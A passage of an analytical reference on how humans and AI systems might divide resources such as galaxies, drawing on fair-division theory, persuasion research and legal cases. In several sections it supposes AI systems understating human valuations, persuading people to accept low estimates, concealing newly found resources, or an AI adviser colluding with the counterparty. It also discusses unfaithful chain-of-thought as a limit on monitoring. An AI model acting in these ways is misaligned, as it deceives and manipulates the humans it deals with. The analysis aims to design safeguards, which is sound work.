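Prices are closer to the question of *w* than personality is. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested a system on 600 combinations of 30 people and 20 products that it had not seen, and scored it separately against answers from two rounds of the survey. The evidence supports applying the system to new people and products within that pricing task, but not to other kinds of question, let alone questions about galaxies.

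Some researchers let a simulation pass hard questions back to the person it simulates. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), simulated online workers answered the questions on which the model's confidence was above 75%, about half of them, and left the rest to the real workers. This is a sensible precaution when estimating actual preferences, but the real person can't help with informed preferences because she hasn't yet learned the facts.

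These tests mostly used small or older language models, so stronger ones may well do better. But they would be better at predicting people's actual answers, and a perfect copy of an uninformed person would reproduce her ignorance too. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that simulations based on Twin-2K-500 reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested. The score counts a simulation's failure to show a real person's bias as an error, whether the simulation modelled her poorly or produced the answer she would give without the bias.

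Accurate predictions also don't show that a system has separated a person's wants from her mistakes. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) divides the information about each respondent into her background and knowledge, how she makes decisions, and what she values. An estimate of informed preferences needs roughly this separation, since one could then change the knowledge and keep the values. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that many different divisions would predict the same answers, so good predictions cannot confirm that this one is right.

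### What a real test would need

Researchers could next give the simulated Nell the facts about galaxies and ask her again, but her answer might only be the model's prediction of how a typical person reacts to such facts. To find out whether the method works, they would have to test it on a subject that they can explain to real people.

To test an estimator, researchers would first record what a sample of people think about something unfamiliar. The estimator would then predict what each person will think after learning more, and the researchers would seal the predictions. They would inform a randomly chosen half of the sample and ask everyone the same questions again. People in the Twin-2K-500 surveys changed nearly a fifth of their answers when they were asked again, so the uninformed half is needed to show how much change the information caused. Deliberative polls already collect answers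 before and after people learn about an issue, but a language model may have read the published results of past polls, so the test would need new ones.

An estimator's score should depend on how well it predicts changes. Suppose 100 people are evenly split on a plan. After a briefing, 20 opponents become supporters and 10 supporters become opponents. An estimator that predicted no change for anyone would be right about 70 people, slightly better than the surrogates' 68%, without accounting for the effect of information at all. One that predicted a net gain of ten supporters would be right about the group but might not be able to identify the 30 people who would switch. The group figure might be enough to estimate a total human claim, but not to divide that claim among people.

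The researchers would also have to check that they had measured informed preferences rather than some other kind of change. They could test whether participants understood the facts, ask them which of their existing aims a new fact served, and vary the order of the briefing. They could also ask participants for their preferences again after some months, as Volandes did after six weeks.

The estimator should not help write the briefing, because it could make its predictions come true by changing what people want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show how an AI that tries to satisfy people's uncertain wants can gain by replacing them with easier ones.

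An estimator that succeeds on a tax reform or a medical treatment could still fail on the uses of galaxies. Researchers could repeat the test on less and less familiar subjects to see how quickly accuracy falls. But people would have to learn about each subject from a source other than the estimator, and there may be no such source for the uses of galaxies.

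## Who should make the estimate when the AI is a party to the division?

The party best placed to say what people would want if they understood galaxies may be the party that pays for the answer. In the running example, the AI systems know what the distant resources can do, and they may also predict people's reactions better than people can. But a higher *w* can cost them part of what they want for themselves. (The applications to humans and AI systems below are this reference's own.)

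Suppose informed people would value the distant resources at 1,000 points, but the AI systems report that value as 200. By the formula *s* = 1/2 − 50/*w*, humans then receive 25% of the distant resources instead of 45%. By informed people's valuation, their whole share is worth 350 of 1,100 points, or about 32%. Humans cannot check the reported figure, because only the AI systems have the knowledge needed to do so.

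If the true value is *w* and the AI systems report *r*, they save 50/*r* − 50/*w* of the distant resources. With a true value of 1,000, this gives:

| Reported value (*r*) | Part of the distant resources humans receive | Part the AI systems save by misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | none |
| 900 | 44.4% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 40% | 5% |
| 200 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | none | 45% |

An AI would gain almost nothing by understating *w* by a tenth, but it could keep everything by understating it tenfold. So people need only an estimator who won't be wrong by a factor of five or ten, or a second source good enough to catch an error that large. When the division is over galaxies, such an error is easy to hide, because leaving one use off the list may be enough to produce it without any false statement.

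Estimators on the human side have the opposite motive. If *w* were really 50, reporting 1,000 would win humans 45% of the distant resources. That share would be worth only 22.5 points to them, and the AI systems would lose 45 points.

### Knowledge, loyalty and accountability

In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, each guardian speaks for one boy, and Teresa decides between the boys. Saying what is good for one party is therefore a separate job from deciding between the parties.

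Imaginary guardians do not lie. Real estimators might, so it also matters whether anyone could catch them.

| Estimator | Knowledge of the goods | Loyalty to humans | Who could hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI counterparty | Best | Gains if humans claim less | Hardly anyone, once the division is final |
| Separate AI adviser | Perhaps nearly as good | Depends on its training | Its developer and outside testers |
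| AI arbiter | Perhaps nearly as good | Owes both sides the same | Both sides, if they can test it |
| Deliberating citizens | Poor without a briefing | Strong, though they may neglect minorities | Other citizens |
| Human trustee body | Poor without advisers | A legal duty | Courts, if the body keeps records |
| People's later selves | Good | Strong, but their values may have changed | Nobody at the time of signing |

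The AI counterparty can still usefully supply facts, such as what a galaxy could power. People can test some of these claims on a small scale, which they can't do with a value of *w*. Someone else should estimate *w* from the facts and look for any that the AI left out.

A separate AI adviser could make the estimate if it were about as capable as the counterparty. But if one company trained both, they might share the same aims, and the adviser might report a low figure to benefit the counterparty. One possible check is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic put hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's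 R1. Both models are now old, so these rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers could detect the omissions because they had planted the hints, whereas nobody would know what an adviser's reasoning about *w* ought to mention.

A truly loyal adviser to humans might exaggerate on their behalf. If it reported 10,000 and the counterparty reported 1, somebody would have to choose between the two estimates.

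Forethought proposes an AI arbiter for a different kind of dispute, wagers between people about open moral questions. The parties would pick a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree in advance on the wording and date of the question, and require the model to pass tests of fairness, openness and rigour. The model could then decide for either side or cancel the deal. Forethought argues that such an arbiter would have no personal ties to the parties and that its biases might be easier to audit than a human's. It concedes that the parties would end up negotiating over the choice of model and prompt.

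When one of the parties is an AI, that negotiation could settle the outcome. Suppose five candidate models would give estimates of 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Picking one at random gives humans 31.5% of the distant resources on average. Now suppose each side may strike two names from the list, as in many human arbitrations, and the AI systems go first. If they can predict the candidates' estimates, they strike the two highest. If the humans cannot, they strike two of the remaining three at random, and their average share falls to about 22%. A random draw without strikes removes the advantage of being able to predict the estimates, as long as the AI systems did not help to write the list.

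If people made the estimate later, they would not have to predict their own wants, but the parties sign before then. The AI systems that people live with in the meantime could also shape what they come to want.

### When asking turns into persuading

An estimator that asks people about galaxies has to give them some information first, and that information can change their answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much AI systems can change people's opinions when used to persuade. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

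In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement, compared with the control group | Further points gained by AI |
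|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

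The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants hardly noticed the false claims, since their feeling that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false.

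An AI system with a stake in *w* might therefore be able to make a low estimate come true by persuading people to accept it. Giving humans a persuasive AI of their own would not fully solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides have such systems, the companies that build them gain leverage because they can decide which positions their models argue for.

The researchers told the AI to persuade, whereas a compact could require an estimator to stay neutral. They also used policies that many participants had presumably heard of. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, so it may also be larger on an unfamiliar question like how to divide galaxies, though nobody has tested this.

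More encouragingly, when the researchers asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An estimator that waited most of a year before asking again would remove most of the influence of one conversation. Waiting might not help with people who talk to AI systems every day, since Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

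### A trustee that could not count the money

The law already requires trustees, who manage property on behalf of others, to act for the beneficiaries and account for what they hold. But this duty may achieve little if the trustee also owes them money, as happened with the United States government and Native American land.

From 1887, Congress divided tribal land into individual parcels, which the government held in trust. The owners could not sell or lease their parcels without the government's approval. By 1934, about 90 million acres, roughly two-thirds of all Native American land, had passed to others. The government kept managing the remaining individual parcels, about 11 million acres by the 1990s. It collected the income from grazing, timber and oil and was supposed to pass it on to the owners. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stresses in *Cobell v. Babbitt* that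 the owners had never chosen this arrangement.

In 1996 Elouise Cobell and other account holders sued. The appeals court described what had gone wrong in *Cobell v. Norton* (Sentelle, 2001). The Interior Department had more than 300,000 accounts on its system but did not know whether that number was right, and the account holders thought there should be over 500,000. The department also did not know the correct balances and had no current address for more than 46,000 accounts. The Treasury regularly allowed old records to be destroyed, even while the trial court was demanding documents. The trial court held the secretaries of both departments in contempt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Destroyed Records on Native Americans, Judge Says*, the judge also criticized the United States for joining an effort to keep a report on the destruction sealed.

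Government auditors had condemned the trustee's bookkeeping for twenty years, and in 1994 Congress created a Special Trustee to oversee reform. But the Interior Secretary kept the power to decide, and the department never requested enough money for the new office. The first Special Trustee resigned in 1999, after the Secretary reorganized the office on his own authority. Sentelle writes that the little progress the government had made seemed to come more from the lawsuit than from its own diligence.

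The courts found it easier to declare a breach than to repair it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012) recounts that in 2003 the trial judge ordered a full historical accounting. A month later Congress suspended the duty to provide one, citing a possible cost of more than $6 billion. In 2006 the appeals court removed the judge from the case because his language about the department suggested bias.

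In 2008 his successor ruled that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress allowed, and estimated the missing sum instead. The account holders asked for about $47 billion, most of it for what they said the government had gained by keeping their money. The judge used a cautious estimate from the government's statistical model, resolving doubts in the account holders' favour, and awarded them $455.6 million. The claim was about 100 times the award, even though the money had passed through real accounts, whereas an estimate of *w* would have no transaction records to draw on.

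The appeals court threw out the finding of impossibility in 2009, and the parties settled that December. The government agreed to pay $1.4 billion to account holders and about $2 billion to buy up parcels that inheritance had split among many owners. In return, the account holders gave up most of their claims about past mismanagement. The settlement became final in 2012. The Department of the Interior's *Three Million Acres of Land Returned to Tribes* (2023) reports that the land programme paid $1.69 billion to more than 123,000 people and brought nearly 3 million acres back into tribal ownership. These are large remedies, but the people with a claim to an accounting received $1,000 each in place of the accounting, and most of them presumably never learned what the government had owed them.

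None of this required a plan to cheat anyone. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia thought that tens of thousands of people might be receiving the wrong amounts, but nobody could tell whether they were. The trustee had little reason to find out, because it would have had to pay any shortfall it discovered. An AI system that estimated *w* and stood to lose from the result would be in the same position.

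The case suggests that a trustee for human claims should be independent of whoever pays and have its own budget and the power to decide. The trustee should also record its evidence about *w* when the parties sign, because a later court may be unable to reconstruct it. The case doesn't show that all trustees fail.

A compact could also treat doubt the way the judge did. If the evidence puts *w* between 200 and 1,000, and the AI systems hold the information that would narrow the range, the trustee could use 1,000. The AI systems would lose 20% of the distant resources if *w* were actually 200, but they could avoid this loss by disclosing what they know. The rule would be much harder to justify if they had nothing to disclose.

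### Estimates that can only raise a claim

A compact could limit the damage from a bad estimate by letting estimates raise the human claim but never lower it below what people's actual preferences support. An estimator then couldn't move people off the Earth on the grounds that they would prefer galaxies if they were better informed, or reduce their share by claiming that they want less than they say they do.

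This protection would disadvantage the AI systems even if everyone were honest. Suppose people say that *w* is 200, and an imprecise estimator is equally likely to report 100 or 1,000. If the estimate replaces the stated figure, humans receive either none of the distant resources or 45%, an average of 22.5%. If it can only raise the claim, they receive 25% or 45%, an average of 35%. The AI systems lose an extra 12.5% of the distant resources on average, because only the errors that favour humans count. If the AI systems' own claims are just, they can fairly object to this loss.

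The AI systems might ask for the same protection, since they too may have missed something, perhaps about living things, that would make the near resources worth far more to them than 1 point. But if neither side could fall below its share in the original division, no estimate could change that division, because humans can gain distant resources only by taking them from the AI systems.

A smaller guarantee avoids the deadlock. If each side is guaranteed half of its total points, scored by what it wants now, the AI systems must keep 50.5 of their 101 points, so humans can receive up to 49.5% of the distant resources. A proportional human share fits within that limit for any *w* up to 10,000.

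None of this stops the AI systems from understating *w*. If people say 1 and the AI systems also report 1, people's position does not change, so someone else has to be able to propose a higher figure.

### Letting people accept or reject the estimate

An estimate could also count only if people *ratified* it by voting for it after hearing what it was based on. This leaves the final decision with actual people. It also suits citizens' abilities, because they can judge whether an explanation connects to anything they care about even if they cannot estimate *w*.

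People may also reject a correct estimate because they don't follow the explanation. At *w* = 1,000, that would leave them with 100 points instead of 550. The AI systems could campaign for a rejection. In the persuasion experiments, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Waiting some months between the explanation and the vote would let much of the effect of any single conversation fade. But nobody could safely use the disputed resources in the meantime, and a compact meant to prevent a conflict might collapse before the vote.

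People have a reason to approve any estimate that gives them more, so a vote in favour is weak evidence that *w* is really 1,000. Asking voters whether they would accept a trade would give better evidence. Someone who valued the distant resources at 1,000 points should be willing to give up a tenth of the near resources, worth 10 points to her, for 2% of the distant ones, worth 20. If most voters approved the estimate but refused this trade, the AI systems could reasonably suspect them of claiming galaxies they do not want. The refusal would not prove this, because voters might doubt that they would ever receive the galaxies.

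A single vote could also hurt the minority with linear preferences. If nine-tenths of humanity were content with the Earth, they could vote down an estimate that mattered only to the remaining tenth. Letting each person ratify a claim only for their own part of the human share would prevent this.

The AI systems would have no vote on an estimate that takes resources from them, because a vote would let them block every increase. They could instead have the right to see the evidence and challenge it before the vote, with limits on the length and speed of their replies.

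## Can a division be fair without knowing what informed people would want?

Any estimate of *w* has to come from someone, and the people and machines that could supply one are either ignorant of the goods or hard to trust. Two parties can avoid the estimate by each taking half of every resource. Both shares are then identical, so neither side has anything to envy, whatever it wants now or learns later. (The applications to humans and AI systems below, and the calculations about *w*, are this reference's own.)

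### Half of everything

Suppose two parties divide several goods completely and can cut each good into pieces that differ only in size. If valuations are additive, a party that receives a fraction of a good gets that fraction of the points it assigns to the good. A party that receives half of every good therefore gets half of its total points, however it assigns them.

Giving each party half of every good is the only division between two parties that is envy-free under every additive valuation. In any other division, one party has less than half of at least one good, say 49% of the helium. If that party cared only about helium, it would value its own share at 49% of the total and the other share at 51%, so it would envy the other party.

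Knowing what the AI systems want doesn't help. If nobody knows anything about informed human preferences, humans need at least half of each good to be sure of a fair share, which leaves the AI systems with at most half of each. As long as the AI systems value every good at least a little, they need all of what is left to get half of the total value by their own preferences.

This safety can leave both sides much worse off. In the running example, each side gets 50.5 points from half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, but 100 from specialization. If people's present valuation is right, equal halves give each side barely more than half of what it could have had, and people give up half of the Earth for stars they don't want.

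The waste shrinks as *w* grows. At *w* = 1,000, a judge who knew *w* could give humans all the near resources and 45% of the distant ones. Humans would get 550 points, the same as from half of each, and the AI systems would get 55 points instead of 50.5.

### Knowing only a range

Often there will be some evidence about *w*, even if it is too weak to support a single figure. Suppose it shows only that *w* lies between 1 and some upper limit *W*. The part of the distant resources that humans need on top of all the near ones never shrinks as *w* grows, so a share that is large enough at *W* is large enough at every lower value. By the formula derived earlier, humans therefore need

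*s* = 1/2 − 50/*W*

of the distant resources. If *W* is 100 or less, they need none. As before, this leaves the AI systems at least half of their own total for any *W* up to 10,000.

The table shows what share of the total value humans would get from holding all the near resources and various amounts of the distant ones, using their informed valuation.

| True *w* | No distant resources | 25% of them (*W* = 200) | 45% of them (*W* = 1,000) | Half of everything instead |
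|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| 200 | 33% | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 46% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| *AI systems' share, by their own valuation* | 99% | 74% | 54% | 50% |

If the limit turns out to be too low, humans who planned for *W* = 1,000 still have at least 45% of the total, however large *w* is, whereas humans who took only the near resources could end up with almost nothing.

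If *W* is above 10,000, equal halves are the only division that is fair over the whole range. Suppose humans start with equal halves and offer distant resources for the AI systems' half of the near resources. The AI systems value that half as much as 0.5% of the distant resources, so they will not accept less. At *w* = 10,000, humans would give up distant resources worth 50 points to them for near resources also worth 50 points, and at any higher *w* they would lose. If *w* were 1, humans would lose by trading near resources for distant ones.

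The same trade leaves room to bargain below that limit. At *W* = 1,000, humans could give up as much as 5% of the distant resources for the other half of the near ones without risking falling below half of the total, and the AI systems would accept 0.5%. Any human share of the distant resources between 45% and 49.5% is therefore fair over the whole range. The formula gives humans 45%, the smallest of these shares, so a negotiator for humans should ask for more.

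A very small departure from strict fairness would make *W* unnecessary. Suppose humans hold all the near resources and exactly half of the distant ones, so that they have at least half of the total at every *w*. The AI systems get 50 points, half a point less than a proportional share. They might well accept this to settle the matter, but they could object that they may themselves be wrong about what the near resources are worth.

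Sometimes it is enough to know how informed people would rank the resources. Halpern and Shah (2021), in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information*, treat people's rankings of goods as partial information about their underlying valuations, because exact numbers can be hard to give. In the running example, if informed people would still rank all the near resources above all the distant ones, *w* is below 100 and the near resources alone are a proportional share. An estimator would have to answer only that yes-or-no question, but if the answer were no, *w* could be any number from 100 up.

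### How much harm do small errors do?

*Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies goods that can't be split, such as paintings. A method allocates them using inaccurate estimates of what each party wants, but the resulting envy depends on the parties' true values.

One simple method is for the parties to take turns, each receiving the remaining item it seems to value most. Suppose two parties divide 100 items worth at most 10 points each, and every estimate is within 1 point of the truth. Neither party will then value the other's share at more than 110 points above its own, according to the formula of Dang and colleagues. At most 10 of those points come from the advantage of picking first, and the other 100 from errors in the estimates.

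No method can rule out those 100 points of envy unless it relies on chance. If all the estimates are the same, they give no way to tell the items apart. Every item one party received might be worth 1 point less than estimated, and every item the other party received might be worth 1 point more. With 50 items each, that adds up to 100 points of envy.

An error that is the same for every item does no harm under this method, because both parties receive the same number of items. But the feared error about galaxies would affect only the distant resources. It could also be 999 points rather than 1, and a guarantee that weakens as the error grows would then offer very little protection.

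### I cut, you choose

In another old method, one party cuts the goods into two shares and the other takes the share it prefers. A cutter who can't predict the choice can still secure half by making two shares that it values equally. As *How to share a cake with a secret agent* (2018) points out, the chooser never has to state any preferences. That seems to suit people who don't know what their informed preferences are.

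However, a cutter who can predict the choice does not need to make the shares equal. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) gives the example of Alice, who loves an item that Bob is indifferent to. If she knows this, she can put all of it in the share she expects him to leave. AI systems that know people value the distant resources at 1 point could offer everything near as one share and everything distant as the other. People would pick the near resources, which would reproduce the original division.

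Suppose the AI systems must instead divide the resources into two shares that they value equally. They could put the near resources and 49.5% of the distant ones in one share and the remaining 50.5% of the distant ones in the other, making each share worth 50.5 points to them. People who think *w* is 1 would gladly pick the share that includes the Earth, and that share would be worth at least half of the total to them at any *w* up to 10,000. A judge enforcing this rule would need to know what the AI systems want, but not what informed people would want.

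It also matters which side proposes the terms. Many business partners agree in advance to separate by a *Texas shootout*, in which one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Suppose half of a firm is worth either 20 or 80, and only one partner knows which. If the uninformed partner names a price of 50, the informed one buys when a half is worth 80 and sells when it is worth 20, gaining 30 either way. If the informed partner has to name the price, he may have to sell for too little if he sets it too low, or overpay if he sets it too high.

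*Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) tested this in experiments. Outcomes were equitable when the better-informed owner had to make the offer, and inequitable when the less-informed owner made it. Without that obligation, owners tend to avoid the procedure. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2010) notes that many contracts contain these clauses but partners rarely use them, and its model predicts that partners with unequal information will prefer ordinary offers to buy or to sell.

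This is evidence for having the AI systems divide and people choose, but only if the AI systems can't foresee what people will choose. The partners also both wanted money, so the uninformed partner could learn from an honest price what the firm was worth to her as well. But people would learn little about what a galaxy is worth to them from an honest statement of what it is worth to an AI system.

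### The seabed rule

International law uses a version of this method to divide the ocean floor. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed outside national waters the common heritage of mankind. Only a few countries could explore it, and developing countries feared that companies from those few would take the best sites before anyone else knew where they were.

The resulting rule is Article 8 of Annex III to the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea (United Nations, 2025). A mining applicant must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over all its data on both. The International Seabed Authority, which manages the seabed under the convention, then has 45 days to pick one part to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm. The applicant can mine only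 the other part.

An applicant who concealed a rich deposit in one part would be gambling, because the Authority might pick that part without knowing about the deposit. The applicant would reliably benefit from concealment only if they could also make the poorer part look slightly better.

The International Seabed Authority (2024) reports that under this rule, applicants have contributed to the reserve about 1.39 million square kilometres of seabed containing polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of ore rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The Authority has allocated about 502,000 square kilometres of this, or 36%, to contractors sponsored by Tonga, Nauru, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, China and Jamaica. One Chinese company's area includes blocks that another Chinese organization had contributed to the reserve.

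Nobody knows whether the two parts were really equal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), nobody had mined the international seabed commercially by October 2024, so there were no yields to compare. The International Seabed Authority also considers the data inadequate for classifying the deposits by the mining industry's usual standards. It found that some applicants had taken samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart and others up to 100 kilometres apart, with different techniques. The Authority was therefore often choosing between two parts that neither it nor the applicant knew well.

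For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants found it so hard to identify two sites of equal value that the Authority now lets them offer it a future stake in a joint venture instead of an area. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust applicants have chosen the stake. A stake is a fraction of whatever the site turns out to contain, so it works like an equal split without anyone needing to know the site's value beforehand.

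A reserved area is of little use to someone who cannot mine it. According to the United Nations, the Enterprise's interim director-general delivered a first report only in 2024, thirty years after the Authority's founding. The original United Nations convention required contractors to license their mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market, but a 1994 agreement dropped this requirement. A compact that gave humans half of the galaxies but no means of reaching them would have the same weakness.

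### Equal for the cutter

The seabed rule compares the two parts by commercial value, which miners and developing countries both measure in money. Humans and AI systems may have no such common measure. If only the AI systems understand the goods, two shares they value equally could be worth very different amounts to humans.

Suppose the distant resources consist of two regions, X and Y, each worth 50 points to the AI systems. Informed humans would value X at 900 points and Y at 100, because X contains something they could use, but people today see no difference. The AI systems offer two shares:

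| Share | Worth to AI systems | Worth to informed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Near resources and 99% of Y | 50.5 | 199 |
| X and 1% of Y | 50.5 | 901 |

People pick the share that includes the Earth and receive 18% of the total value by their informed valuation. This can happen without the AI systems cheating. They value both shares equally, so they gain nothing directly from this cut but have no reason to avoid it. They might profit later if people discovered what X was good for and wanted to buy it.

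People who distrust their own valuation could toss a coin to pick a share. Under any additive valuation, the two shares add up to the total, so a random pick is worth half the total on average, or 550 of 1,100 points in this example. But the actual result would be either 199 or 901 points, with a 50% chance that people would lose the Earth. Splitting X and Y each in half gives the same average without the gamble.

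### Things that cannot be halved

Equal halves remain envy-free even if valuations are not additive, because nobody can prefer one of two identical shares. But both halves may be useless, as with a reactor that works only as a whole.

This problem doesn't arise for many technologies because both sides can have a full copy. A vaccine recipe is just as useful to people if AI systems also know it. The hard cases are a single machine that nobody can duplicate and a weapon whose value depends on the other side not having it.

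*Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) discusses a weaker standard for indivisible goods, under which one party may envy another as long as removing one good from the other's share would end the envy. This standard is reasonable for dividing the contents of a house but poor when one good is the only machine that could defeat the other side, because giving one side that machine would still meet the standard. The parties could instead draw lots for the machine, take turns with it, run it jointly or agree to destroy it. Drawing lots is fair before the draw but leaves the loser at the winner's mercy.

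### Resources missing from the list

An equal split works well when people know what they are dividing but not all of its future uses. Mine owners who kept half of their uranium ore in 1930 would have kept half of its later value as reactor fuel without having heard of fission. But people cannot split a resource that nobody has thought to list. A treaty in 1800 that divided all land, water and minerals would not have covered radio frequencies.

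A compact could also require the parties to split anything it does not list. But whichever side discovered a new resource could still use it without telling the other, and that side would probably be the AI systems.

Goods in the same broad category can also differ in value. If a compact treats all galaxies as one good and lets the AI systems pick their half, they can take every galaxy of the most useful kind. The parties could prevent this by drawing lots for each galaxy. If a million galaxies had some valuable property that nobody had noticed, each side would almost certainly receive between 49.8% and 50.2% of them, but if only one galaxy had it, one side would get that galaxy and the other would get none. Drawing lots would also intermix the two sides' territories, which might make both harder to defend.

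### Why half?

The equal-split theorem assumes that each side is entitled to half, but the result extends to other fractions. If humans are entitled to a third, the only division that guarantees both sides their due under any additive valuations gives humans a third of every good. *The complexity of cake cutting with unequal shares* (2017) studies methods of division for parties with different entitlements, and it also takes the entitlements as given.

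Dividing equally among individuals would not give a stable answer, because AI systems can copy themselves. If there were 8 billion people and 8 billion AI systems, each side would get half. If the AI systems then made enough copies to number 792 billion, humans would get 1%. Dividing equally among parties has a similar flaw, since AI systems that split into two parties could claim two-thirds. Any such count would have to be set before either side could change it.

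People could also argue that the near resources are already theirs and that only the distant ones are open to division. Splitting the distant resources equally would then produce the division that leaves the AI systems half a point short. The AI systems might reply that they deserve more than half of the distant resources because humans could never reach most galaxies without them. Each side could keep adding such arguments. An equal split has the practical advantage of favouring neither side's arguments, and two parties who can't agree on what they deserve might still settle on it.

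## Should the division be left open to later correction?

Equal halves protect people from their own ignorance, but they can waste most of what the two sides would gain by specializing. Another way to allow for ignorance is to put off the final division, or to sign one that people can change once they know more. (The applications to humans and AI systems below, and the calculations about *w*, are this reference's own.)

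### What waiting is worth

Suppose humans hold all the near resources and 45% of the distant ones. AI systems offer a medical technology worth 60 points to humans in exchange for the 45%. Humans think there is a 90% chance that *w* is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The 45% is worth about 45 points to them on average, so selling looks sensible.

Now suppose people will learn the true *w* in ten years, and the offer will still stand.

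| What humans do | If *w* is 1 (90%) | If *w* is 1,000 (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Keep the resources whatever they learn | 0.45 | 450 | 45 |
| Wait, then decide | 60 | 450 | 99 |

Waiting is worth 39 points more than selling now, although selling now is better than never selling. Economists call this gain *quasi-option value*, or often just *option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It credits the idea to Claude Henry and to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They had in mind wilderness that developers could permanently destroy.

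The gain disappears if people will learn nothing in the ten years. It also disappears if they can undo the sale, because they could then take the technology now and buy the galaxies back later for the same 60 points. They could not buy them back in the running example, because AI systems value everything near the Earth at most 1% as much as the distant resources.

Waiting also causes harm, such as the deaths of people who lack the medicine. If this harm exceeds 39 points, people should sell now, but they may not have to sell everything. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is not all or nothing. Here, AI systems would lose very little by sharing a copy of a medical technology, so they might accept a small part of the 45% for it.

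The calculation also assumes that people know *w* might be 1,000. People who have never imagined a use for galaxies would give that value no chance and conclude that waiting gains them nothing. They could still reason that resources often acquire uses nobody foresaw, as uranium ore did, but they couldn't work out from this how many points to put in the table.

The galaxies will hardly change in the meantime. The nearest large one is about 2.5 million light years away, so even a hundred-year delay makes little difference to when anyone could use it. The balance of power between the two sides could change much faster.

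### Deals that depend on not knowing

Forethought argues that some good deals are possible only while both sides are uncertain. In its example, two great powers each face even odds of getting 10,000 units of resources or 1. If they have *logarithmic* preferences, valuing every tenfold increase equally, each would settle for a certain 100. By sharing, each could get 5,000, so together they have 9,800 units to bargain over beyond the 100 that each would accept.

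That surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

The stronger power would still accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92%.

Forethought shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, even though the weaker power's luck may turn. Suppose the stronger power's chance is 80%, which leaves about 8,400 units to bargain over. If both sides have estimated the odds properly, they can't expect the chance to drift in a particular direction, so it might be equally likely to rise to 90% or fall to 70%. The surplus would then be about 6,000 or 9,350 units, an average of about 7,700. The average falls because a move towards certainty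 removes more surplus than an equal move away from it adds.

Forethought is discussing states and individuals here. If the same reasoning applied to a compact with AI systems, humans who were evenly matched with them today could ask for half of the resources. Humans who waited until the AI systems had a 99% chance of winning could get at most 9%. AI systems with linear preferences would demand even more, because they gain nothing from avoiding risk. With a 60% chance of winning, they would accept no less than about 60% of the resources, and with a 99% chance, no less than about 99%.

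This conflicts with the case for waiting. People would probably learn what galaxies are good for from much more capable AI systems, whose arrival would also shift the odds against humans. Humans might find out that *w* is 1,000 only after they had become too weak to claim anything.

### Safeguards for early deals

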